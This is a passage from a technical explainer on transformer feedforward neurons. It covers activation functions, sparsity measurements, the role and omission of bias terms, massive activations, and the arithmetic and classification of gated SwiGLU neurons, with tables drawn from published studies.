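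Squared ReLU has the same threshold as ReLU but squares positive pre-activations. A positive pre-activation three times as large as another gives an activation nine times as large, so strong matches between the input and the neuron's input vector count for much more than weak ones.

As the pre-activation z decreases from zero, GELU and SiLU fall to a minimum and then rise back toward zero. The minimum is about −0.17 at z = −0.75 for GELU and about −0.28 at z = −1.28 for SiLU. Below the z where the minimum occurs, the usual relation between match and activation reverses, so at z = −3 a small increase in z makes a SiLU neuron's activation more negative. Two different pre-activations can also give the same negative activation, so the pre-activation can't always be recovered from the activation alone.

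### What it means for a neuron to be off

When a ReLU neuron is off, its activation is exactly zero, so it adds nothing to the residual stream. A small change in the input doesn't change this unless it brings the pre-activation above zero. The same is true of squared ReLU.

Apart from rounding, a GELU or SiLU neuron's activation is zero only when its pre-activation z is zero, so treating every negative pre-activation as "off" misses part of what the neuron contributes. At z = −1, for example, a SiLU neuron adds −0.269 times its output vector, which is more than a third as large as what it adds at z = 1 and in the opposite direction.

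Small activations can also add up. Suppose 2,048 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and their output vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. Their contributions partly cancel, but the sum still has a length of about 0.1 × √2,048, or 4.5, the same as the contribution of a single neuron with an activation of 4.5.

An alternative definition counts a neuron as off when removing its contribution makes no practical difference. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured this in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. At each token, they kept enough of the largest activations to make up a chosen share of the total absolute value and set the rest to zero. They then looked for the largest fraction of zeros that let a model keep 99% of its original accuracy on a set of standard tests.

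That fraction tended to grow with model size and varied considerably between tests. A neuron that counts as off for one task may therefore matter for another. The fraction also depends on the choice of a 99% threshold, and fewer neurons would count as off under a stricter one.

Gated neurons like Llama's multiply two readings of the input, a gate and a second reading, so a neuron with a small gate value won't necessarily have a small activation if the second reading is large. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which neurons to switch off in Llama 3.2 3B without retraining it. With 85% of neurons off, choosing them by the size of the second reading gave an average accuracy 9.8 percentage points higher than choosing them by the gate.

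### How few ReLU neurons fire

Because ReLU produces exact zeros, Li, You and colleagues (2022) could count them in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, which studied T5, a family of text models from Google, and image transformers. Before training, about half of the activations were above zero, as expected when random weights give positive and negative pre-activations equally often. After training, the average share fell to 3.0% in T5-Base and 6.3% in an image transformer of similar size. T5-Base has 3,072 neurons per layer, so about 92 per layer fired for a typical token, though the share ranged from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers.

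Different tokens activate different small sets of neurons. Li and colleagues measured how often each neuron fired in the first layer of a trained T5 model over 409,600 tokens. Every neuron fired at least occasionally, but about 93.5% fired on fewer than one token in ten, and a few fired on about half. The low average therefore doesn't come from a few neurons that always fire and others that never do.

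It is important to specify which tokens a count of active neurons covers. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) distinguishes between the number of neurons that fire on one token, anywhere in a sequence, and anywhere in a batch of sequences. The sequence and batch counts can be much larger than the single-token count.

Larger T5 models had a smaller share of firing neurons. When Li and colleagues made the layers wider, the share fell but the number of firing neurons rose. In a 32-layer model, fewer than 1% of the neurons fired in many of the middle layers.

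A neuron that rarely fires may respond to something specific, but its rare firing alone doesn't prove it. In other experiments in the paper, Li and colleagues trained image transformers on random labels, on random images, and on an endless supply of random images with random labels. The activations still became sparse, which suggests that neurons responding to rare concepts can't be the whole explanation. With completely random labels, in every layer, fewer than 10% of neurons fired. Li and colleagues suspect that the training process itself is responsible, and they show in a simplified model that the first steps of training push activations down.

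*ReLU Strikes Back* reports that 96% to 97% of activations were zero in three of Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, compared with 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in the first Llama 7B, which uses SiLU in its gate. Mirzadeh and colleagues cared about zeros mainly because a computer can skip the corresponding rows of W_out. Skipping these rows reduced the arithmetic per token by 32% in OPT 6.7B.

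They then replaced the smooth functions with ReLU and trained the models further on 30 billion tokens.

| Model | Zeros before | Zeros after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 1% | 94% | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 7B | 0% | 62% | 68.4% | 67.1% |

The distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during the extra training, so most of Falcon's pre-activations must have been negative before the switch, and GELU had been turning them into small negative numbers instead of zeros. The contrast between 1% and 94% reflects the activation function more than how selective the neurons were. Llama's 62% shows that the models also differed in how often their pre-activations were negative.

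Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained versions of OPT 1.3B from scratch on 100 billion tokens with ReLU, GELU, SiLU and a function between SiLU and ReLU. At least at this size, the choice of function had a large effect on the neurons' activations but little effect on the models' performance.

### What current models use

Most developers nevertheless moved away from plain ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), gated layers have largely replaced ReLU and GELU layers, and the most common kind is SwiGLU, used in models such as Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. SwiGLU applies SiLU to one linear projection of the input and multiplies the result by a second projection. Szatkowski and colleagues also report that current language models mostly use gated layers with SiLU or GELU, so their activations have no exact zeros to count.

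Squared ReLU is an alternative that still outputs exactly zero for negative inputs. Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, compared it with SwiGLU in mixture-of-experts models with equal parameter counts, using perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actual next token. At 152 million parameters, the average perplexity over three runs was 18.97 for squared ReLU and 19.40 for SwiGLU.

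Ge also built experts that contain both kinds of neuron and add up their outputs. In the largest such model, with 1.03 billion parameters, 85.75% of the squared ReLU activations were exactly zero, compared with about 0% for the SwiGLU neurons in the same experts. The mixed design had lower perplexity than SwiGLU alone in all 11 larger configurations, by 0.30% to 1.65%. These results show that neurons can output exact zeros without much loss in performance. But the gains and the models are small, and each configuration was trained only once, so the results don't show that developers of large models have chosen the wrong function.

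### SoLU, an activation function designed for readable neurons

If the activation function is what makes the axes special, a different function might bring features closer to them. *Softmax Linear Units* tested this idea in 2022. The authors, at Anthropic, started from the approximation GELU(z) ≈ z × σ(1.7z) and replaced σ with softmax, which compares all the neurons in the layer with one another:

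SoLU(z) = z × softmax(z)

Here z is the whole vector of pre-activations, and the multiplication is elementwise. Each neuron's activation depends on the other neurons' pre-activations as well as its own. The axes remain privileged, because softmax exponentiates each coordinate separately before dividing by the sum.

| Pre-activations | SoLU activations, rounded |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
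| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |

The first two vectors both have length 4. SoLU leaves the one along a single neuron's axis almost unchanged, but shrinks the one spread over four neurons to length 1. In the third, the large values suppress the small ones. SoLU was meant to discourage the network from spreading a feature across many neurons.

With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm straight after SoLU fixed this. Every SoLU model with the extra LayerNorm performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. The models had 1 to 64 layers, and the largest had about 50 billion parameters.

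To find out whether the neurons had become easier to understand, some of the authors rated 660 random neurons without knowing which model each came from. The sample included 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, plus 60 from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. The rater usually saw 20 snippets of text on which the neuron fired strongly, with the firing tokens highlighted. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule could explain at least 80% of the strongest firings.

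| Models | Ordinary neurons rated interpretable | SoLU neurons rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU itself may account for only part of the improvement. In the 64-layer models, the gap is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. "Softmax Linear Units" suggests that neurons in large models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, but leaves open whether this explains the smaller gap.

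One rater found about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable and the other two found about 40%, while all three found about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. The stricter rater seemed less willing to ignore weak firings.

The authors' main worry was about the LayerNorm that had restored performance. LayerNorm's output doesn't depend on a vector's overall scale, so if SoLU shrinks a whole vector, LayerNorm enlarges it again. The denominator in softmax is the same for every neuron, and it cancels:

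LayerNorm(z × softmax(z)) = LayerNorm(z × e^z)

A model that used z × e^z in place of SoLU would therefore compute exactly the same outputs. The denominator affects only the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the raters examined. A feature spread over many neurons could produce only negligible activations there and still have a large effect on the model after the LayerNorm rescales them.

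Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of this in a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but the difference was striking enough to convince them. They concluded that SoLU probably makes some features easier to see and others harder, and that a researcher who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had seen everything.

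After publication they also became more pessimistic about the rating itself, because further experiments made them doubt that a neuron with one clear theme in its strongest firings has one theme at all activation levels. SoLU makes this problem worse, because it could raise a neuron's rating just by pushing unrelated responses down to levels the raters never saw.

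## What a bias does and why many models omit it

The feedforward layer of the 2017 transformer has two learned constants that the general formula g(xW_in)W_out leaves out. With them, the layer is

FFN(x) = g(xW_in + b_in)W_out + b_out

The inner bias b_in has one number per neuron, which the layer adds to that neuron's pre-activation before applying g. The outer bias b_out has one number per coordinate of the residual stream. The layer adds the same b_out at every position, regardless of the token or which neurons fire, so it does not belong to any neuron.

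Many current models, including Llama and Gemma, have no biases in their feedforward layers. They probably lose little, because a neuron can get the same effect from any part of its input that hardly changes from token to token.

### The inner bias sets a threshold

If a ReLU neuron has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a weight of 1 on both, and a bias of −1, it computes their logical AND.

| a | b | a + b − 1 | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
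|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single ReLU neuron can't compute the AND of a and b without a bias. To output zero at (1, 0) and (0, 1), both weights must be zero or negative, but then the neuron also outputs zero at (1, 1). Two neurons can compute it, since ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − b) gives the right answer for all four inputs. Multiplying a by b also works, and this is roughly what gated neurons do.

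The bias also controls how selective a neuron is. In a model of width 4,096, the earlier example neuron's pre-activations for inputs in random directions follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1. Without a bias, the neuron would fire for half of these inputs. A bias of −2 would cut that to about 2.3%.

### What a layer without biases can't do

A ReLU layer without biases scales with its input: FFN(cx) = c × FFN(x) for any positive c. Each neuron's boundary passes through the origin, and a neuron that fires on x also fires on every positive multiple of x, so the layer can't filter out an input just because it is weak. For example, at (0.5, 0.5), the AND neuron with a bias of −1 outputs 0, while the two-neuron version without biases outputs 0.5.

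Without biases, ReLU neurons that share an input vector all bend at zero along that direction. Three of them therefore can't be combined to build the bump, which needs bends at three different places.

GELU and SiLU don't scale this way. SiLU(2) is 1.76, while twice SiLU(1) is 1.46. But both functions still cross zero at z = 0, so without a bias that crossing must also pass through the origin.

The scaling property is less limiting than it sounds, because normalisation gives all the layer's inputs about the same length. A neuron without a bias is still restricted by angle, since its pre-activation is positive exactly when the input is less than 90 degrees from the neuron's input weight vector.

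### A constant input can replace the bias

Suppose the stream has a third coordinate that is always 1. A neuron with input vector (1, 1, −1) and no bias then has the pre-activation a + b − 1, as before, so it still outputs 1 when both a and b are 1, and 0 otherwise. RMSNorm doesn't change these outputs. It divides the whole vector by one positive number, which can't change the sign of the pre-activation, and it leaves (1, 1, 1) unchanged because that vector's root mean square is already 1.

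The constant can be spread across several coordinates. If every input has roughly the same dot product k with some direction u, adding (b/k)u to a neuron's input weights adds roughly b to its pre-activation. The larger k is, the smaller the change to the weights.

The two kinds of threshold behave differently when another large value enters the stream, because normalisation shrinks the constant coordinate along with the others but doesn't change a true bias. Suppose a fourth coordinate, which the neuron doesn't read, has the value 5. The vector (1, 1, 1, 5) has a root mean square of about 2.65. A neuron with weight 1 on a and b and a true bias of −1 now gets 2/2.65 − 1 = −0.24 and stays off, although both a and b are 1. The neuron that uses the constant coordinate gets (1 + 1 − 1)/2.65 = 0.38 and fires.

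A nearly constant coordinate of the normalised input can also replace the outer bias. A neuron that reads only that coordinate has nearly the same activation on every token, so it adds nearly the same vector to every token's stream. In models with outer biases, every token's stream also contains the sum of the outer biases from earlier layers, which later neurons can use as a constant.

### Do trained models contain such constants?

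Measurements of T5 suggest that a layer's inputs can make up for a missing bias. T5's feedforward layers have no biases and its normalisation adds no constant, yet Li and colleagues found that only 3.0% of activations in T5-Base were above zero. Since nothing in the layer lowers the pre-activations, something in the inputs must make most of them negative. The simplest explanation is a component shared by most tokens, though a skewed distribution of inputs could have a similar effect.

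*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It reports that a handful of values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, these values occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude was about 0.2.

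Setting four of these values to zero made the model's perplexity overflow to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages instead left accuracy at 68.94%. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe the values as biases because the model needs them but works about as well when they are held constant.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test on many more models and found that not all of them depend on these values. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text.

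| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

Normalisation turns a token with massive values into something close to a fixed vector. If a token has values of 2,557 and −1,507 in a stream of width 4,096, RMSNorm divides every coordinate by about 46. Those two values become roughly 55 and −32, and a typical value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, call these near-constant vectors implicit parameters of the model. They found that in Llama 2 7B, the second feedforward layer writes the massive values and the 31st cancels them.

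Massive values sit on only a few tokens, so a feedforward neuron processing an ordinary word in the middle of a sentence has no such constant at its own position. The values can still reach it through attention. Later heads give most of their weight to the tokens with massive values, and Sun, Chen and colleagues found that these tokens contribute nearly the same vector at every position. This adds a shared vector to every token's stream, but probably a small one, because the vectors that attention copies from these tokens are unusually short.

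Massive values also don't seem to be a response to missing feedforward biases. GPT-2 develops massive values even though it has biases, while Owen and colleagues found none in OLMo 2, which has no biases. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2's attention heads an extra learned key and value to serve as an explicit bias, the massive values disappeared, which suggests that attention was the part of the model that needed the constant they provided.

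*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports fixed coordinates that more closely match the constant coordinate in the AND example. They are large on nearly all tokens in Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. In Qwen3-Next, for instance, coordinate 1572 stands out across tokens even though the model has no prominent massive values.

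But these coordinates may do little as direct inputs to neurons. RMSNorm's learned weights are close to 1 for most coordinates, but Qiu and colleagues found weights as low as 0.004 for the large coordinate in a model they trained. Their explanation is that the large coordinate raises the number RMSNorm divides by, so it mainly shrinks the other coordinates. A neuron could still use what is left of the large coordinate as a bias by putting a large weight on it.

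Constant directions exist, and the algebra shows that they can contribute to a feedforward neuron's threshold. None of this work measured how much of the threshold comes from them, so their role in trained models is still an inference.

### Why developers dropped biases

Biases use too little memory for that to be the reason models omit them. A feedforward layer of width 4,096 with 16,384 neurons has 16,384 inner and 4,096 outer biases, or 20,480 in total. Its two matrices hold about 134 million weights, so the biases add about 0.015%.

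The practice of omitting biases seems to have started with little explanation. The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), mentions removing a bias only in the normalisation step and leaves testing the effect to future work. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) writes out the original feedforward layer with both biases, then drops them to follow T5's code. A footnote says this is "in the interest of ML fairness", a pun on bias in the sense of prejudice. The paper gives no technical reason, though its gated layers became the standard design.

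A technical reason for omitting biases came from PaLM, a large language model that Google described in 2022. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that PaLM's developers found training more stable without biases in the linear layers and normalisation steps. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats this and lists Llama and Gemma among the models that leave biases out. Neither source gives figures for the improvement.

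Another reason to omit biases is speed. *Cramming* (2022) describes an attempt to train the best possible variant of BERT, an older Google language model, on one graphics card in one day. At a fixed model size, the result depended mostly on how many training steps fitted into the day. Removing the biases from all linear layers made each step faster and left the number of parameters almost unchanged.

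*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes a counterexample, a large vision model that keeps both feedforward biases because they improved quality without reducing speed. The model does omit biases from the normalisation steps and from the query, key and value projections, which improved its use of the hardware by 3%.

Later developers may have inherited the choice to omit biases. Sun, Canziani and colleagues note that Llama's design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

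Some language models keep both feedforward biases, including GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released for research. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, include both in the layer formula for their study of Pythia's neurons. A more recent exception is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. In its published code, every expert has inner and outer biases.

### Comparisons with and without biases

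Few experiments change only the biases. Before dropping biases from Falcon, its developers trained two versions of a model with three billion parameters, one with biases in its linear layers and one without. Both scored 0.807 on predicting held-out text, and their average accuracy on the main set of tests was 54.5% with biases and 54.4% without.

*An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) made the comparison at three widths, in models with 4.7 million to 1.2 billion non-embedding parameters. The table gives the loss (lower is better) at the best learning rate.

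| Width | Without biases | With biases |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.695 | 3.705 |
| 512 | 2.953 | 2.947 |
| 2,048 | 2.511 | 2.529 |

Biases helped slightly at one width and hurt slightly at the other two. Lingle used the same random seed throughout, so differences this small could be due to chance. Lingle concluded that biases do not reliably improve quality.

A third comparison tests biases on attention keys, so it has no bearing on feedforward neurons. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) reports that GPT-2 reached a loss of 2.9251 with these biases and 2.9250 without. The result had to be a tie because a key bias adds the same amount to all the scores that one token gives to the others, and softmax cancels it.

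The evidence for this common choice is thin. Both experiments changed the attention and feedforward biases together, so they don't show the effect of the feedforward biases alone, or separate the inner bias from the outer one. The main argument for omitting biases is about stability at large scale, but both experiments used models far smaller than PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. Still, the results make it unlikely that small language models lose much without biases.

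### What changes when analysing neurons

In a model with biases, when a neuron fires depends on both its input vector and its bias. Comparing the biases of different neurons directly can be misleading, because doubling a ReLU neuron's input vector and bias while halving its output vector leaves its contribution to the layer's output unchanged. The ratio −b/|w_in| is safer to compare, since it gives the distance from the origin to the boundary where the neuron starts to fire. If the model uses LayerNorm with a learned constant β, the neuron's full bias is b + β·w_in, so a layer can have working inner biases even when its code has no b_in.

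In a model without biases, whatever does the bias's job is inside the input vector. One way to find it is to average the layer's inputs over many tokens. Call the average m. Then

z = (x − m)·w_in + m·w_in

The second term is the same for every token and equals the neuron's average pre-activation. If it is strongly negative, the neuron stays off unless the rest of the input makes a positive contribution large enough to offset it. Subtracting m from the inputs before studying them removes this term and therefore the neuron's usual threshold.

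Comparisons of weights can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose the AND neuron has the output vector (1, 1, 0). With a true bias, its input vector is also (1, 1, 0), so their cosine is 1. With the constant coordinate, its input vector is (1, 1, −1) and the cosine falls to 0.82, although the neuron computes the same function. Gerstner and Schütze left bias terms out of their analysis of input and output vectors. This omits nothing for a model such as OLMo, which has no biases, but their cosines can still include a part of the input vector that only sets a threshold.

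Omitting biases makes it simpler to account for a layer's output. Without biases, the output is zero when every neuron is off, but with an outer bias it is b_out. An inner bias also breaks the rule that a ReLU layer's output equals its Jacobian times its input. For the AND neuron at (1, 1), the slopes alone give 2, and the bias of −1 brings the output to 1.

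## Gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the input

In most current language models, a neuron takes two dot products with its input, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. The formula for the layer is

FFN(x) = (SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_out

where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. W_gate and W_up each have one column per neuron. This is SwiGLU, named after Swish, another name for SiLU, and the gated linear unit, or GLU. GeGLU, which Google's Gemma models use, has GELU in place of SiLU.

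A single neuron adds

SiLU(x·w_gate) × (x·w_up) × w_out

to the residual stream. Its gate vector w_gate gives the gate reading g, its up vector w_up gives the up reading u, and its activation is SiLU(g) × u. Take the input (0.5, 1, −1) from the earlier toy example, and a neuron with gate vector (1, 2, 0.5), up vector (1, 0, 2) and output vector (0, −0.4, 1). The gate reading is 2 and the up reading is −1.5. SiLU turns the 2 into 1.76, so the activation is −2.64 and the neuron adds (0, 1.06, −2.64).

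An ungated neuron always reads along the same direction. For a gated neuron, a small change δ in the input changes the activation by about

SiLU′(g) × u × (δ·w_gate) + SiLU(g) × (δ·w_up)

so the direction that raises the activation fastest is a mix of the two input vectors, and the mix depends on the input. In the example it is −1.64 times the gate vector plus 1.76 times the up vector.

The multiplication is nonlinear even without SiLU. The layer would then be (xW_gate ⊙ xW_up)W_out, which doesn't collapse into a single matrix because each activation is a weighted sum of products of pairs of input coordinates. The multiplication also distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions in activation space, because mixing two neurons' readings would produce products of one neuron's gate reading with the other's up reading, which the original neurons don't compute.

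### Shazeer's comparison

Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in 2016, which apply the sigmoid function σ to one of the two readings. They also suggested a "bilinear" version that applies no function to either. In 2020, Shazeer put both versions into the transformer's feedforward layer, along with three new ones that used ReLU, GELU or SiLU instead of σ, and compared all five with ordinary layers.

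The test model was the base version of T5, with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers of width 768. Its ordinary feedforward layers have 3,072 neurons. A gated neuron has three vectors instead of two, so Shazeer cut the gated layers by a third, to 2,048 neurons. Both kinds of layer then have 4,718,592 weights and need the same amount of arithmetic.

Each model learned to fill in missing stretches of text. The table shows log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) and, after further training, average scores on two collections of language-understanding tests (higher is better).

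| Layer | Log-perplexity, 65,536 steps | Log-perplexity, 524,288 steps | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 |
| GELU | 1.983 | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 |
| SiLU | 1.994 | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | 1.982 | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 |
| Bilinear (no function) | 1.960 | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 |
| ReGLU (ReLU gate) | 1.953 | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 |
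| SwiGLU (SiLU gate) | 1.944 | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 |
| GeGLU (GELU gate) | 1.942 | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 |

After full training, every gated layer beat every ungated one on log-perplexity, despite having a third fewer neurons. The best result, 1.633 for GeGLU, corresponds to a perplexity about 4% lower than ReLU's. To measure chance variation, Shazeer trained four models of each kind for the shorter period. The standard deviations were between 0.003 and 0.010, so the gap between GeGLU and ReLU is far too large to be noise, but the smaller gap between GeGLU and SwiGLU could be.

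The bilinear layer has no activation function, yet it beat ReLU by 0.029, about two-thirds of GeGLU's advantage. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from multiplying two readings, and less from the activation function on the gate.

The scores on language tests are noisier. On SuperGLUE, every gated layer scored higher than every ungated one, but on GLUE the bilinear layer scored slightly lower than ReLU and GELU. In the T5 paper, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.24 on GLUE and 0.42 on SuperGLUE, which is as large as many of the differences here.

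Shazeer gave no reason for the improvement: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

### Faster training as an explanation

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that gating mainly makes networks train faster. The argument starts from the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, which measures how the output for one example would respond to a change in each weight. If two examples have nearly parallel gradients, a training step that changes the output for one also changes it for the other, so the network is slow to learn to treat them differently.

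They analyse a wide network with one layer of ReLU neurons, then add a gate. For examples x and x′, the gate multiplies the dot product of the two gradients by about

x·x′ / d

where d is the input width. With inputs of length √d, this factor is 1 when the two examples are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Gating therefore leaves each example's overlap with itself alone and shrinks its overlap with the others.

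The effect on training speed depends on the matrix that holds these dot products for all pairs of training examples. The matrix's condition number κ is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, and the training error after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times the initial error. For n random Gaussian inputs, Lyu and colleagues show that κ grows like n/d without the gate and like n/d² with it, so this bound shrinks much faster with the gate.

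They also compared gated and ungated versions of GPT-2 and an image transformer. At the same training error, the two versions had about the same gap between training error and error on new data. Gating helped the models fit their training data sooner, but didn't otherwise make them generalise better.

Shazeer's figures weakly support this account. Every gated layer's advantage over ReLU was smaller after 524,288 steps than after 65,536, with GeGLU's falling from 0.055 to 0.044 and SwiGLU's from 0.053 to 0.041, but differences between models often shrink as their losses fall. The theory is also about one-layer networks that stay close to their random starting weights, which are very different from large language models. The explanation is plausible and better than the one Shazeer offered, but it has not been established.

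### The four combinations of signs

Both readings can be positive or negative, so a gated neuron has four cases where a ReLU neuron has two.

| Gate reading | SiLU of the gate reading | Up reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 1.5 | −0.40 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −1.5 | 0.40 |

When the gate reading is positive, the neuron can add or subtract any amount of its output vector, depending on the up reading. An ungated GELU or SiLU neuron can subtract only small amounts.

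The last row is a "double negative", in which both readings are negative and the activation is positive. This happens in the toy neuron above if the second coordinate of its input falls from 1 to −0.5. The up reading stays at −1.5, but the gate reading drops from 2 to −1, and the neuron now adds (0, −0.16, 0.40), a small step in the opposite direction from before.

The two cases with a negative gate reading usually give weak activations, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. When both readings are negative, an activation of 2.64 requires an up reading of −9.5 or lower. A very negative gate reading brings the activation close to zero. With a ReLU gate, both cases give exactly zero.

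Weak activations may still matter. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set negative gate readings to zero in a few neurons of each layer and left positive readings unchanged. They chose the neurons whose gate readings on ordinary text were distributed least like a bell curve. Changing 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and changing 5% doubled that of Qwen3 8B. The same change to randomly chosen neurons did much less damage.

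Changing 1% of neurons also made Llama worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. When Kong and colleagues raised perplexity by the same amount using about 40% of the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, its grammar scores barely changed. So the negative side of SiLU matters for at least a small group of neurons. The experiment removed both negative-gate cases together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from double negatives, which *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) links to a model's ability to reason.

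### Flipping two signs changes nothing

If the up vector and the output vector both change sign, the neuron's contribution stays the same:

SiLU(g) × (−u) × (−w_out) = SiLU(g) × u × w_out

Multiplying the up vector by any nonzero number and dividing the output vector by the same number also leaves what the neuron computes unchanged. The gate vector can't be rescaled this way, because SiLU treats positive and negative readings differently.

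As a result, the sign of a gated neuron's activation has no meaning on its own. Two copies of a model could differ only in these signs and behave identically, but the same neuron would have opposite activations on the same text. The label "double negative" also depends on the choice of sign, since flipping the up vector makes a negative up reading positive. The sign of the gate reading and the vector the neuron adds to the stream are the same in both copies, so they are safe to compare.

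A neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an example of this. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) described its output vector as pointing away from the token "again" and reported activations between −3.48 and 5.12. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, shows the same neuron with the signs of two vectors flipped, so the output vector points towards "again" and activations are between −5.12 and 3.48.

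In the 2026 version, the gate vector and the up vector both point away from "again". On real text, the gate reading was positive and the up reading negative for 67.7% of tokens. For inputs in random directions, the two readings would have opposite signs only about 25% of the time, because the cosine between the vectors is about 0.72. A component shared by most inputs, of the kind that can replace a bias, could push the two readings toward opposite signs.

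The activations were clearly connected to "again" only when both readings were negative, which happened on 17.34% of tokens. The strongest of these activations came where "again" was already a likely next word, such as after "once", and the neuron made it more likely. None of them exceeded 1.58, so a researcher who listed only the neuron's largest positive and negative activations would have missed them, and would have seen mainly adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead", along with examples that have no obvious pattern.

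### Logic without a bias

A gated neuron can compute AND without the bias that a ReLU neuron needs. For inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, a neuron with gate vector (1, 0) and up vector (0, 1) has activation SiLU(a) × b, which is 0.73 when both inputs are 1 and exactly 0 otherwise. Lengthening the up vector to (0, 1.37) raises the 0.73 to 1.

One gated neuron can even compute XOR, which no single ReLU neuron can do with or without a bias. The gate vector (1, −1) and the up vector (1.37, −3.72) give

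| a | b | Gate reading | Up reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −3.72 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2.35 | 0 |

The third row relies on multiplying two negative numbers, so the trick fails with a ReLU gate. These weights are chosen by hand, and trained neurons may never do this. Even so, the example shows that counting neurons can understate what a gated layer can compute.

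### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze used the three cosines between a gated neuron's gate, up and output vectors to classify every feedforward neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The classes depend on whether the output vector aligns with the up vector, the gate vector, both or neither. The classification ignores the sign of the cosine between the gate and output vectors, because flipping the signs of both the up and output vectors reverses it without changing what the neuron computes.

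The last column of the table gives the number of neurons in OLMo-7B.

| Class | Cosine of up and output vectors | Cosine of gate and output vectors, ignoring sign | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 260 (0.1%) |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 122,347 (34.7%) |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 847 (0.2%) |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 12,483 (3.5%) |
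| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 23,942 (6.8%) |
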